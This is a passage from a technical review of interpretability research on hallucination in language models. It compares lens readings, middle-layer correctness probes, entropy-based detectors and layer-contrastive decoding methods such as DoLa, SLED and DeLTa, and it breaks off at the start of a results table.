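| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 85.9% | 27.3 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 77.7% | 46.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 71.0% | 29.4 | 23 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 27.1% | 26.3 | 24 |

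Without the default, the averages are between 72% and 82% of the depth, except in Pythia-6.9B, where only 54 questions remain. These values are too low if some of the omitted answers first became readable at the final layer. Still, when a correct token becomes readable through the lens, it usually does so several layers before the output.

Loosening the threshold to k = 100 doesn't solve the problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, 64.7% of the correct tokens still never ranked in the top 100 before the final layer, which Gao takes as a sign that the result is robust. However, a token ranked below 100th one layer before the output would have to climb at least 91 places in a single layer to reach the top 10. This may happen for some answers, but in many other cases the model probably wasn't going to give the correct answer at all.

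The differences between types of question raise the same doubt. Answers in the category "Logical Falsehood" emerged at layer 22.1 on average, while every answer in History, Psychology and Weather had the value 28. Gao suggests that models can compute logical answers in earlier layers but have to retrieve memorized ones at the end. This is plausible, since a logic question contains most of what is needed to answer it, but the default would also give every question in those three categories the same value if the correct token never appeared.

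In a check on 100 questions, the later tokens of an answer emerged within half a layer of the first token on average. This is odd because Gupta and colleagues found that later tokens emerge far earlier once the model has the start of the answer. The expected gap between first and later tokens would disappear if most tokens of both kinds had received the default value.

### Sentiment labels and instruction tuning

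To show that late emergence is specific to facts, Gao ran the same measurement on sentiment labelling of short texts, a task that needs no factual recall. The late share fell to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and 2.0% in Mistral-7B, but it was 49.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and 100% in Pythia-6.9B and Gemma-7B.

Gao leaves Pythia and Gemma out of the comparison because they can't do the task without solved examples, so their 100% doesn't show that sentiment emerges late. The exclusion is sensible, but the same reasoning applies to the factual questions. A model that can't answer a TruthfulQA question also gets a "late" score for it, and the paper doesn't filter out those cases.

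The control is also easier for a reason unrelated to facts. Its answer is one of two sentiment labels, whereas an open factual question has no fixed list of options. Permitted options tend to reach the top ranks well before a model chooses among them. In the sentiment test of Gupta and colleagues, which included four solved examples, Pythia-6.9B favoured "positive" on average up to the last layer. With k = 10, both labels count as having emerged by then, even if the model has not yet judged the text. The low rates for Qwen and Mistral may therefore show only that the two labels reach the top ranks early in these models.

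Perhaps the most informative result in the paper comes from a pilot with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, where the late share was 37.3%, compared with 85.9% for the base model. Gao links the differences between models to their attention designs, with the caveat that no experiment has varied the design alone. But instruction tuning lowered the share by almost 49 points, over three times the gap between Qwen and Llama, without changing the design. This is probably because a tuned model is more willing to answer the question, so the right token is more often a serious candidate for the output.

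Facts still became readable fairly late in the tuned model, on average at 91% of the depth, or about layer 24 of 28 with the final layer left out. By this estimate, most correct tokens became readable before the last layer, but typically only about four layers earlier.

### Facts that the model gets right

Studies that keep only correct answers usually find them in earlier layers. In the successful runs of Jiang and colleagues, the right token ranked first before the output in 78% of cases. Gupta and colleagues used facts from the MQuAKE dataset and kept the prompts that each model completed correctly. Under the tuned lens, single-token answers emerged around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers. The first token of a longer answer emerged around layer 25 in both.

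Pythia-6.9B also has the highest late share in Gao's data, 93.4%. The two studies used different questions and mainly different lenses, so the restriction to correct answers can't explain the whole contrast. The tuned lens may also show an answer before the model has retrieved it. But we should expect a contrast of this kind if the 93.4% consists largely of answers that Pythia never gives.

Restricting the data to correct answers biases it toward easier facts, and predictions tend to settle earlier on easy examples. Some of the early emergence that Gupta and colleagues found may therefore be due to the questions being easy.

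A fair test would start with questions where the model's most probable continuation is correct. It would use answers whose first token identifies the fact, and separately count any that never reach the top 10 at the output. It would then track the model's own wrong answers by the same rule, on similar prompts and at similar final probabilities. Gao tracked only correct tokens, so even if all of them surfaced late, that would not show whether wrong answers surface earlier, later or at the same depth.

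### Early guesses at common words

A prediction read from an early layer can also be right without the model recalling a fact, because very common words such as "the" dominate the early layers' predictions. Gupta and colleagues found that tokens outside the thousand most frequent are the top prediction for only about 10% of texts in the early layers, and that this share roughly quadruples by the final layer. Their explanation is that in the first layers, attention has gathered little context and the middle MLPs have not yet supplied any facts. The safest guess is then a common word, since the ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of English Wikipedia.

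Later layers replace nearly all of the rarer tokens that rank first at layer 1, but about a fifth of the common words that rank first there still do so at the output. If a correct answer begins with "The", that token can rank first from layer 1 to the output, even though the model has retrieved nothing about the question at layer 1. A name or date, whether true or false, usually has to replace a common word to rank first.

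In Gao's check with the tuned lens, the late share was 85.7%, compared with 85.9% under the logit lens, and 74.9% of questions had the same emergence layer under both. Gao takes this to rule out an artefact of the lens. However, the average emergence layer was 25.1 under the tuned lens and 27.3 under the logit lens. Because so many questions were at layer 28 in both cases, the correct tokens that surfaced earlier must have done so around layer 8 on average under the tuned lens and layer 23 under the logit lens. The lenses therefore differ by about 15 layers on the only answers whose emergence was observed. Common first tokens may be one cause, because the tuned lens tends to rank them high from the start and the logit lens does not.

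The early guesses may come partly from the lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared several lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens only because of b_l, the constant vector it adds. That vector is the same for every text, so it can't carry information about a particular question. Gupta and colleagues' test with a retrained lens suggests otherwise. Either way, a common word at an early layer is weak evidence about whether the model has retrieved a fact.

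### At the subject, at the last position, and in words

A fact can be "represented earlier" in three senses. The information may be present at the subject's tokens, or it may have reached the last position, where the model makes its prediction. It may also be in vocabulary form at that position, meaning that the unembedding gives the right word a high score. A model can have a fact at the subject's tokens in its early layers but not have it in vocabulary form until near the output.

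In an invented 28-layer model given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the vector at "Music" contains enough by layer 8 for later layers to find "Apple", though "Apple" ranks 1,000th there. At layer 18, attention brings the owner's identity to "by", but in coordinates that the logit lens decodes badly, and "Apple" ranks 300th. The next layers rotate and strengthen this content into a form the lens can decode, and "Apple" enters the top 10 at layer 25 and ranks first at layer 28. A lens study with k = 1, which counts only the top-ranked token, would detect the fact only at the final layer, although it was present at the subject from layer 8 and at the last position from layer 18.

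Each claim needs a different experiment. Restoring or patching the vector at the subject shows whether the subject's tokens carry the information. Researchers can test whether it has reached the last position by blocking attention from there to the subject from a given layer onward. If the model still answers correctly, the information had already reached the last position or another position that the model could still read. The lens shows only whether the information is in vocabulary form.

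Gao used the lens, so the high rates in late layers are compatible with facts being stored in earlier ones. Gao also makes this point, and cites the three-step account by Geva and colleagues as a reason to expect that correct answers won't be visible until late layers.

Cheang and colleagues found that the model has a strong representation of the subject both when it produces a true fact and when it produces an associated hallucination. So even if true facts have an early basis at the subject, whatever the lens shows at the last position, that would separate them only from unassociated errors.

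### What the Jacobian lens shows

The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues rests on a matrix, J_l, that measures how small changes in a vector at layer l affect the final vectors. They averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J_l = average of ∂x_L(t′) / ∂x_l(t), for t′ ≥ t

JacobianLens(x_l) = W_U · Norm(J_l · x_l)

Here L is the final layer, and t and t′ are positions in the text. If J_l were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. Averaging over many prompts removes the effects a vector has only in a particular text and keeps its general tendency to produce a word.

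The lens often reveals recalled facts in the middle layers when they are intermediate steps toward an answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to identify the animal before it can answer "8". "Spider" is readable in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant" in the model's vectors, the answer changed to "6". Across 50 similar prompts, these swaps produced the intended new answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

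This is good evidence that a true fact can have a stable representation well before the output, since the content is readable and changing it changes the answer. But "spider" is an intermediate fact, and swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer. In another example, the lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the depth onward. A researcher using only the tuned lens would have concluded that the answer came first.

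The subject of a fact can likewise be readable as a word in earlier layers than the fact itself. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in the middle layers of prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, and the model answered each one for China. The same edit changed all three answers, which suggests that later layers retrieved the specific fact from the country's representation. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, which were only weakly present in the lens.

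Information can also shape the output without being in vocabulary form. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, so it was using the line length, but no number was readable in the lens. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. Numbers became readable only when the researchers asked how long a line was, and the same swap then changed the answer from 46 to 65.

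Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at each position across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, hardly changed even with the widest band. On TriviaQA, which asks open questions, Sonnet 4.5 fell well below Haiku 4.5's normal score. Apparently, recalling a fact often depends on these middle-layer word directions, but choosing one from a list doesn't. The overall scores don't show which facts the model failed to recall or how the removal caused the failures.

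The output token mostly becomes readable in late layers. On ordinary text, the Jacobian lens almost never ranks the model's next token near the top in the early layers. Starting about 38% of the way through the layers, its success rate rises slowly, then steeply in the last few layers. The measurement covers all kinds of words, whether true, false or neither, so a steep rise near the output is not specific to hallucinations.

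The paper's one relevant result on factual errors concerns errors that the researchers wrote. They began the model's reply with a false statement, such as a wrong capital city, and read the lens immediately afterwards. Words such as "false", "despite" and "although" were common in the readings, both in the finished model and in its base version. In this condition and a similar one with an obviously wrong choice, the finished model nearly always corrected the error or ended its reply. But the false statement was already in the text when these words appeared in the readings, so the experiment does not show whether such words are readable before a model writes an error of its own.

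## What probes of the middle layers detect

Probes can detect signs of an error that don't correspond to any single word, and they often separate correct answers from wrong ones better in the middle layers than at the output. But a probe for correctness outputs only a score, and a vector can support a good score without containing the right answer. Better separation in the middle layers therefore doesn't show that the right answer is present there and lost in the last layers.

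### From true statements to a model's own answers

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell had models read true and false statements about topics such as cities and chemical elements, then trained a small neural network to tell the two apart from the models' hidden states. On topics left out of its training, the network labelled between 71% and 83% of statements correctly on average, depending on the model. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* that the experiments covered only five layers of a 32-layer model (16, 20, 24, 28 and the last), and that some of the intermediate ones worked best. Most of the statements were not the model's own, so the experiment showed that hidden states differ between true and false text that a model reads, but left open whether they also differ when the model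 itself makes a mistake.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, first released in 2024, Orgad, Toker and colleagues probed models' own answers. Probes detected errors much better at the tokens that state the answer than at the end of the reply or the prompt. In the reply "The capital of Australia is Sydney, which lies on the coast", for example, "Sydney" states the answer, while the last token belongs to a remark about the coast. Wang and colleagues point out that finding the answer tokens usually takes the reference answer or a second language model.

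Orgad and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one task often failed on another. When a probe did transfer, it often did no better than a detector based on the model's output probabilities. They concluded that models encode truth in several ways rather than through one universal signal.

More recent probes have transferred better, but over a narrower range of tasks. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B with one of four question-answering benchmarks and tested them on the others. Given only the question, most of these detectors had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.88. Three of the benchmarks consist of short factual questions, and the fourth, MMLU-Pro, has multiple-choice questions that often require several steps of reasoning. Orgad and colleagues used more varied tasks, including judging sentiment. A probe may well transfer between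 question-answering benchmarks and still fail on a different kind of task.

### Recognizing an answer that the model did not give

In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one that the probe scored highest. This helped most on questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer, including some where it usually gave the same wrong one. They describe the model in those last cases as encoding the right answer but consistently producing a wrong one.

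Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues proposed a way to measure this gap in *Inside-Out*, a 2025 paper on hidden factual knowledge. For each question, they collected correct and incorrect answers and paired every correct one with every incorrect one. Knowledge of the question is then the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all correct–incorrect pairs

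The score can come from the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens (external) or from a probe of its hidden states (internal). Suppose a question has two correct wordings and five wrong answers, which makes ten pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. If the probabilities rank the correct answer higher in five pairs and the probe does so in seven, external knowledge is 0.5 and internal knowledge is 0.7, a relative gap of 40%. Gekhman and colleagues found the same average gap across three open-weight models. For some questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

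K is in effect an AUROC calculated within one question. This makes it more informative than the usual detection scores, which compare answers to different questions. A detector can score well across questions just by recognizing hard ones, but this doesn't help it rank "Canberra" above "Sydney" as answers to the same question.

Still, to score "Canberra", the researchers have to put it into the text, so the probe scores states that the model computed from the question and the candidate together. When the model writes "Sydney" by itself, it never processes "Canberra" in this way. The experiment shows that the model's states can help to recognize the right answer. The overwriting view requires that "Canberra" ranked first in the middle layers during the run that ended in "Sydney", and the experiment does not show this.

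Part of the gap may also arise because the probe was trained on labelled answers to similar questions, while the token probabilities were not adjusted using any such labels. The within-question comparison rules out question difficulty as an explanation, but the probe could still have learned which kinds of answers tend to be right.

### Where the signal is strongest

The detector in *DRIFT* is a small transformer of 4 to 30 million parameters that takes the hidden states of one layer as input. Bhatnagar and colleagues used GPT-4o to label each answer as correct or incorrect. On WebQuestions, a benchmark of questions about named entities, the detector's AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 0.877 around layer 20 of 28 and gradually declined in later layers.

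Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models*, used linear probes on correct and incorrect answer options from TruthfulQA. The probes performed best close to half depth in all three models, with AUROCs of 0.754 for OPT-125M, 0.888 for Phi-3-mini and 0.898 for LLaMA-3-8B.

In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertain the logit lens's prediction is at each layer and tested how well this uncertainty alone identifies hallucinations. The layers where this worked best range from the second to the last. Layer numbers in the table start at 1.

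| Study | Model | Questions | Best layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | WebQuestions | about 20 of 28 | 71% |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | WebQuestions | about 14 of 32 | 44% |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | WebQuestions | about 28 of 35 | 80% |
| Yocam and colleagues | OPT-125M | TruthfulQA | 6 of 12 | 50% |
| Yocam and colleagues | Phi-3-mini | TruthfulQA | 17 of 32 | 53% |
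| Yocam and colleagues | LLaMA-3-8B | TruthfulQA | 15 of 32 | 47% |
| Yang and colleagues | LLaMA-3-8B | SQuAD2 | 12 of 32 | 38% |
| Yang and colleagues | LLaMA-3-8B | TriviaQA | 32 of 32 | 100% |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | SQuAD2 | 3 of 42 | 7% |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 41 of 42 | 98% |

Two other papers favour the deeper layers, on less evidence. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, report stronger separation in the deeper layers of LLaMA-2-7B, but they infer this from the weights of a classifier that uses all layers together and give no scores for individual layers. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, tested an untrained confidence score based on how well a layer's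 vector aligns with the unembedding vector of its top token. They published AUROCs only for the last three layers. The final layer had the highest of these in 9 of 12 combinations of model and reasoning task, but the results do not show how the middle layers compare.

### Why the best layers disagree

Methods disagree about the best layer partly because they use different signals. Yang et al. and Liu et al. both compute their scores by applying the model's final normalization and unembedding to a layer's output. These scores should improve as the prediction becomes decodable into vocabulary tokens, which for recalled facts often happens late. A trained probe can use any direction in the vector, whether or not it corresponds to words. The best layer of LLaMA-3-8B can therefore be 15 for one method and 32 for the other without contradiction.

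The best layer also depends on the questions. With the same model and measure, it is layer 32 on TriviaQA and layer 12 on SQuAD2. TriviaQA questions come without a source text, while SQuAD2 supplies a passage that may or may not contain the answer. Yang and colleagues suggest that the signal appears late when the model has to recall the answer from its parameters. But Salehmohamed and colleagues also used SQuAD2, with the passage, and found the stronger signal in deep layers, so the choice of dataset can't fully explain the difference.

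Those two studies also define errors differently. Salehmohamed and colleagues had LLaMA-2 write its own answers and asked another model whether the passage supported them. Under this rule, a true statement counts as a hallucination if the passage doesn't support it. Yang and colleagues instead gave the model ready-made answers and used the benchmark's labels. Yocam and colleagues also used labeled, ready-made answers, which the model under test may never have given, so only some of these probes detect mistakes the model itself made.

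The exact peaks are also uncertain because Yocam and colleagues evaluated each layer on only 150 examples, about half of them hallucinated. At an AUROC of 0.9, the standard error for a sample this size is roughly 0.025. LLaMA-3-8B scored 0.898 at layer 15, 0.889 at layer 16 and 0.874 at layer 21, so its peak could easily lie several layers away. The decline towards the output is better supported, especially in OPT-125M, where the AUROC fell from 0.754 to 0.585. The decline was modest in the larger models, and LLaMA-3-8B still had an AUROC of 0.835 at its last layer.

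Bhatnagar and colleagues argue that such declines occur because the last layers discard information about confidence, which isn't needed to predict the next token. A small decline only partly fits this explanation, since most of the signal evidently survives. It is also possible that the last layers keep the information but rearrange the vector so that the information is harder to detect with a small probe.

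### Token position and the choice of layer

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of layers. They trained a separate probe on every layer, using five question-answering datasets, and found that the best layer was always an intermediate one but varied with the dataset and the model. They also found that part of the apparent difference between models came from the position of the probe.

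Of the two main models, Mistral-7B-Instruct usually stops after one sentence, while LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct often continues after answering, up to the 30-token limit. When the question was whether the director Scott Derrickson and the filmmaker Ed Wood had the same nationality, LLaMA's reply began with "No", explained that both were American, and ended with "So the answer is yes". Other replies became repetitive or changed subject. A probe at the last token of such a reply reads a state that may have little to do with the first answer.

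When Wang and colleagues moved the probe to the end of the first sentence, the average AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.875 for LLaMA, but only from 0.853 to 0.869 for Mistral. The two models' layer profiles also became more alike. Papers that probe the last token of replies of different lengths could therefore report different best layers even if the models represent their answers in much the same way.

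To explain the remaining variation, Wang and colleagues looked at intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions needed to describe how a set of vectors varies. A layer may have 4,096 numbers per vector, while the vectors for a set of answers vary along far fewer directions. The estimate uses the distances from each vector to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. For vectors that fill a space of d dimensions, the average of ln(r₂/r₁) is 1/d:

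d ≈ 1 / average of ln(r₂/r₁)

If a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically about 10% farther away than its nearest, the logarithm of the ratio of the two distances is about 0.1 and the dimension is about 10. If it is typically about 5% farther away, the dimension is about 20. The two distances are closer to equal in higher dimensions because more of the space around a point lies far from it.

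Intrinsic dimension usually rises to a peak in the middle layers and often reaches a second, higher peak near the output. Wang and colleagues propose that the first peak reflects abstract meaning, which is useful for detecting errors, while the second reflects details of wording that return as the model prepares its next token. Their rule for selecting a layer takes the first peak that the next few layers don't exceed. It needs no labels and picks layers close to the best one. The depth of the first peak varies across datasets and models, which would explain why no fixed layer works for all of them.

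The rule is convenient, but its success only modestly supports this explanation. On the five datasets, it averaged 0.7253 for LLaMA, while choosing the layer whose probe had the lowest validation loss averaged 0.7250. For Mistral, the averages were 0.853 and 0.846. The advantage was clearer in summarization, where the scores for Mistral were 0.771 and 0.712. Wang and colleagues also report that layers chosen by the rule work well for sorting news articles by topic and Wikipedia entries by category. This supports the link to meaning, but it also suggests that middle layers are good for many kinds of probe, so a middle-layer peak for correctness may not be specific to truth.

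### Detecting errors from entropy alone

Most of these detectors learn a direction, or a more complicated pattern, in the hidden states. *TriLens* first reduces every layer to three numbers. Yang and colleagues apply the logit lens to the output of attention, the output of the MLP and the residual stream, and calculate the entropy of each resulting distribution:

H = −Σ p(w) · ln p(w), summed over all tokens w

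Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. In the invented example of the model that answers "Lyon" instead of "Paris", the probabilities at layer 20 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which gives an entropy of 0.83 nats. At the final layer they are 0.11, 0.84 and 0.04, and the entropy falls to 0.52 nats because the prediction has become more certain, even though it is now wrong.

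A 32-layer model yields 96 such numbers for each answer. Yang and colleagues train a small classifier on them, so the method needs labelled examples, but it doesn't need to learn a truth direction in the hidden states. Across three models and four benchmarks, its AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 and was the highest of seven methods in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, where a probe of the kind Azaria and Mitchell used scored 0.83 and *TriLens* scored 0.81.

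These features don't record which answer has which probability. If "Paris" and "Lyon" swapped probabilities at layer 20, the entropy would still be 0.83. The classifier therefore can't use these features to determine which answer the model ranks highest or which is correct, but it still identifies most hallucinations in these benchmarks. So a detector can perform very well without access to a representation of the truth.

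*TriLens* also shows why a single best layer can be misleading. For Qwen2.5-7B on HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and hallucinated answers, the residual stream's entropy at the best layer had an AUROC of only 0.633. Using the entropy at all layers raised this to 0.848, and adding attention and the MLPs raised it to 0.905. Most of the useful information was in the pattern across layers. Salehmohamed and colleagues found something similar with hidden states. Their detectors that modelled interactions between layers did better than one that averaged over the layers.

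High entropy may partly reflect surprise, because the model is processing an answer it might never have generated. The model's own confident errors should therefore be harder to detect from entropy. Yang and colleagues didn't test associated hallucinations separately, but in Cheang and colleagues' data, output probability distinguished these errors from facts no better than chance. Entropy in the middle layers could still differ between the two, though there is no particular reason to expect a large difference.

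### What a correctness score leaves open

Suppose that the vector at some middle layer has two parts:

x = a + c · w

The part a identifies the answer the model is about to give, such as "Sydney". The direction w carries information about whether the answer is likely to be wrong, and c is the strength of that signal. If a is at right angles to w, a linear probe along w recovers c and is unaffected by a. It can therefore give the same high score to "Sydney", a wrong date of birth and an error whose wording the model hasn't yet determined.

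A strong error signal in the middle layers is compatible with every account of how the error arises. If a model wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital, "Sydney" could already be stable in those layers, "Canberra" could rank first and be overtaken later, or there could be no answer yet, only a sign that recall has failed. The hypothesis about late fabrication requires the last case, but the probe score is the same in all three. To distinguish them, an experimenter would have to decode the wrong answer itself from the middle layers, for instance with a probe that predicts which of several wrong cities the model will name.

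The probes rule out the strongest form of the hypothesis, that the middle layers contain no information related to the fabrication. Something in those layers differs between right and wrong answers well before the output. It is less clear whether the model uses this difference. Yocam and colleagues tried to suppress the 50 neurons most associated with hallucination at the best layer. LLaMA-3-8B then got 33 of 100 multiple-choice questions right instead of 29, while the two smaller models each got one fewer right. This is little evidence of a causal role, given so few questions.

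### Evidence from the question and from the answer

Bhatnagar and colleagues ran their detector on the question before the model had written any of its answer, and it reached an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.87, depending on the model and benchmark. Adding the answer tokens raised the AUROC by 1 to 7 points. A question-only detector can't distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect answer to the same question, because it has to give both the same score. It estimates how likely the model is to fail on that question, and the popularity of the subject may provide much of the information needed for that estimate.

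Bhatnagar and colleagues write that their method can detect missing knowledge but not errors learned from false training data or mistakes in reasoning. They don't test this claim, since their labels treat all wrong answers alike. The claim is consistent with Cheang and colleagues' finding that detectors track whether the model recalls something about the subject rather than whether the answer is true.

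After the model has answered, a detector can combine two kinds of evidence that *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo et al., ACL 2026) distinguishes. Question-anchored evidence depends on information that flows from the question to the answer tokens, so blocking attention to the question changes the probe's prediction. Answer-anchored evidence comes from the answer itself and remains when that attention is blocked. Luo and colleagues also tested this distinction with patching.

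If a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, the relation between the answer and the question is question-anchored evidence of the error. The same answer would be correct if the question had asked for Australia's largest city. A vague or generic answer may look unreliable whatever the question was. Question-anchored verdicts tend to concern better-known entities, for which the model has more knowledge to connect with the answer. With obscure subjects, the probe seems to rely more on the answer itself.

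This may be one reason why probes transfer poorly between some tasks. A probe that detects generic answers about obscure people would be of little use for detecting confident mistakes about famous ones. It may also affect the layer profiles, because question-anchored evidence reaches the answer tokens only after attention has moved it there, while some answer-anchored evidence could be available from the answer's own tokens in early layers. The best layer to probe in a mixed dataset would then depend on how many errors of each kind the dataset contains. Measuring a separate layer profile for each kind of evidence, on answers the model generated itself, would test this.

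## What happens when late layers are amplified, discounted or skipped

If the last layers replace true answers with false ones, giving those layers less weight should make a model more accurate. If they complete the recall of facts, giving them more weight should help. Researchers have tried both by changing decoding, the step that turns a model's scores into a choice of token. They have reported gains from both kinds of method, even though these methods seem to test the rival views directly because, unlike probes, they change what the model writes.

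### DoLa: subtracting an earlier layer

The best-known method for amplifying the late layers is *DoLa* (decoding by contrasting layers), from Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023). They noticed that in the 32-layer LLaMA-7B, predictions of function words and words copied from the question hardly changed after the middle layers. Predictions of names and dates, such as "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", still changed a lot in the last few layers, possibly because those layers were adding factual knowledge. In their illustration, the wrong answer, "Seattle", has a similar probability at every layer, while the right answer, "Olympia", becomes more probable in the higher layers.

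DoLa chooses each token in three steps:

1. It applies the logit lens to a set of candidate layers and picks the layer M whose distribution has the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence from that of the final layer N.
2. It scores each token x by subtracting log-probabilities: log q_N(x) − log q_M(x).
3. It discards every token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's, then applies softmax to the remaining scores.

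The following invented example has two candidate layers and four tokens. The prompt asks for the capital of Washington State.

| Token | Layer 8 | Layer 24 | Final layer | Final ÷ layer 8 | After DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.450 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 0.12 |
| Olympia | 0.050 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 8.0 | 0.86 |
| the | 0.499 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| purple | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 20 | discarded |

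The divergence from the final layer is 0.17 nats for layer 8 and 0.02 for layer 24, so DoLa picks layer 8. Because the scores are logarithms of ratios, softmax divides each ratio by the sum of the ratios that remain. "Olympia" gets a probability of 8.0 / 9.27, or 0.86, and overtakes "Seattle". Without the third step, "purple" would have the highest score, because its tiny probability grew twentyfold.

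DoLa raises the probability of tokens that gain probability in later layers, whether or not they are true. Suppose "Olympia" and "Seattle" swap probabilities at layer 8, so that the correct answer, "Olympia", leads there and later layers replace it with "Seattle". DoLa then raises the probability of the wrong answer from 0.50 to 0.91.

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. DoLa raised the share of open-ended TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points. On FACTOR, where the model must recognize the true continuation of a text, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 3.7 points.

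The open-ended gains don't always reflect better recall. DoLa lowered the 33-billion-parameter model's share of truthful replies from 62.5% to 56.4%. The combined score still rose because the model answered "I have no comment" 8% of the time instead of 38%, and such a reply counts as truthful but uninformative. When asked about the effects of red shoes, for example, the model originally declined to comment, but with DoLa it made a false claim. In another case, DoLa corrected the model's date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 2, 1776.

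TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice score, MC1, which is the share of questions where the model assigns the single correct answer a higher probability than any other listed answer. DoLa raised MC1 from 25.6% to 32.2% for the smallest model, but by less than one percentage point for two of the larger ones, and lowered it slightly for the 33-billion-parameter model.

The choice of layer matters, since picking M at random gave worse results than ordinary decoding. For LLaMA-7B, validation favoured candidates from the upper half of the layers on TruthfulQA and from the lower half on FACTOR and reasoning problems. Chuang and colleagues suggest that lower layers suit long answers, where many tokens are not factual. DoLa didn't improve factuality in a small GPT-2, which they attribute to small models having less distinct knowledge at different layers.

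### SLED and DeLTa: following the trend

DoLa's rule for picking a layer has a weakness. With LLaMA-2-7B, it did worse when it could choose from all the layers than when it could choose only from the lower half, although a good rule should benefit from more options. Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024), in *SLED*, avoid the choice by using every earlier layer. For each layer n, they give token i a weight proportional to

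max(0, cos(logits_n − logits_N, P_n − e_i))²

Here P_n is the distribution at layer n, and e_i is the distribution that puts all its probability on token i. The cosine tends to be large when the token's logit rose between layer n and the final layer by more than those of its competitors. SLED combines the weights from all layers into one weight m_i per token and adjusts the final logits:

new logit_i = logit_i − (α/τ) · (p_i − m_i)

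Here p_i is the token's final probability, α sets the strength of the correction, and τ is the softmax temperature, usually 1. If "Olympia" has a probability of 0.40 and a weight of 0.70, its logit rises by 0.3α. The formula keeps the original logits, so the correction can be gentler than DoLa's.

Zhang and colleagues describe the weights as an estimate of the model's latent knowledge, and Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in the Google Research post *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*, describe SLED as aligning the output with the model's "intrinsic knowledge". The weights depend on what changed between the earlier layers and the output, so these descriptions need not mean that SLED recovers facts from the earlier layers. In one example, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat calculated five hours of overtime as "5 x $10 = $50", leaving out the overtime rate of 1.2. SLED's estimates favoured "x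 1.2" even at layer 1. That layer had almost certainly not worked out the overtime rule, so the estimate must come mainly from how much the right tokens gained by the final layer.

To support the method, Zhang and colleagues compared the predictions at each layer of three LLaMA-2 models with the text of 200 true claims from FACTOR. The final layer's predictions were closest to the actual text. This fits the view that late layers complete facts, but all the claims were true and many of their tokens would not have been facts, so an average over them can't show what the last layers do when the model is about to make an error.

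Zhang and colleagues report that SLED improves on existing decoding methods by up to 20% across LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Gemma models, but its settings must be chosen carefully. To compare SLED with a newer method, *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) searched for the best combination of SLED's two main settings separately for each model, using the mathematics benchmark GSM8K.

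In *DeLTa*, He, Takase and colleagues (2025) predict the logits of an imaginary layer after the last one. They fit a straight line to each token's logits from some middle layer to the last one and extend it. Suppose that at layers 30 to 32, the last three, the logit of "Seattle" is 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2, while that of "Olympia" is 4.0, 5.0 and 6.0. At layer 33, "Seattle" would reach 6.3 and "Olympia" 7.0, so the model would answer "Olympia". Das, Jin and colleagues (2024) had already extended the probabilities of selected tokens past the last layer in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, and had questioned the assumption that the last layer is the most reliable.

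DeLTa also uses DoLa's filter, which discards tokens with a low probability at the final layer. He et al. tested this filter by itself. The table gives accuracy in percent on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, and on GSM8K.

| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary decoding | Filter alone | DeLTa |
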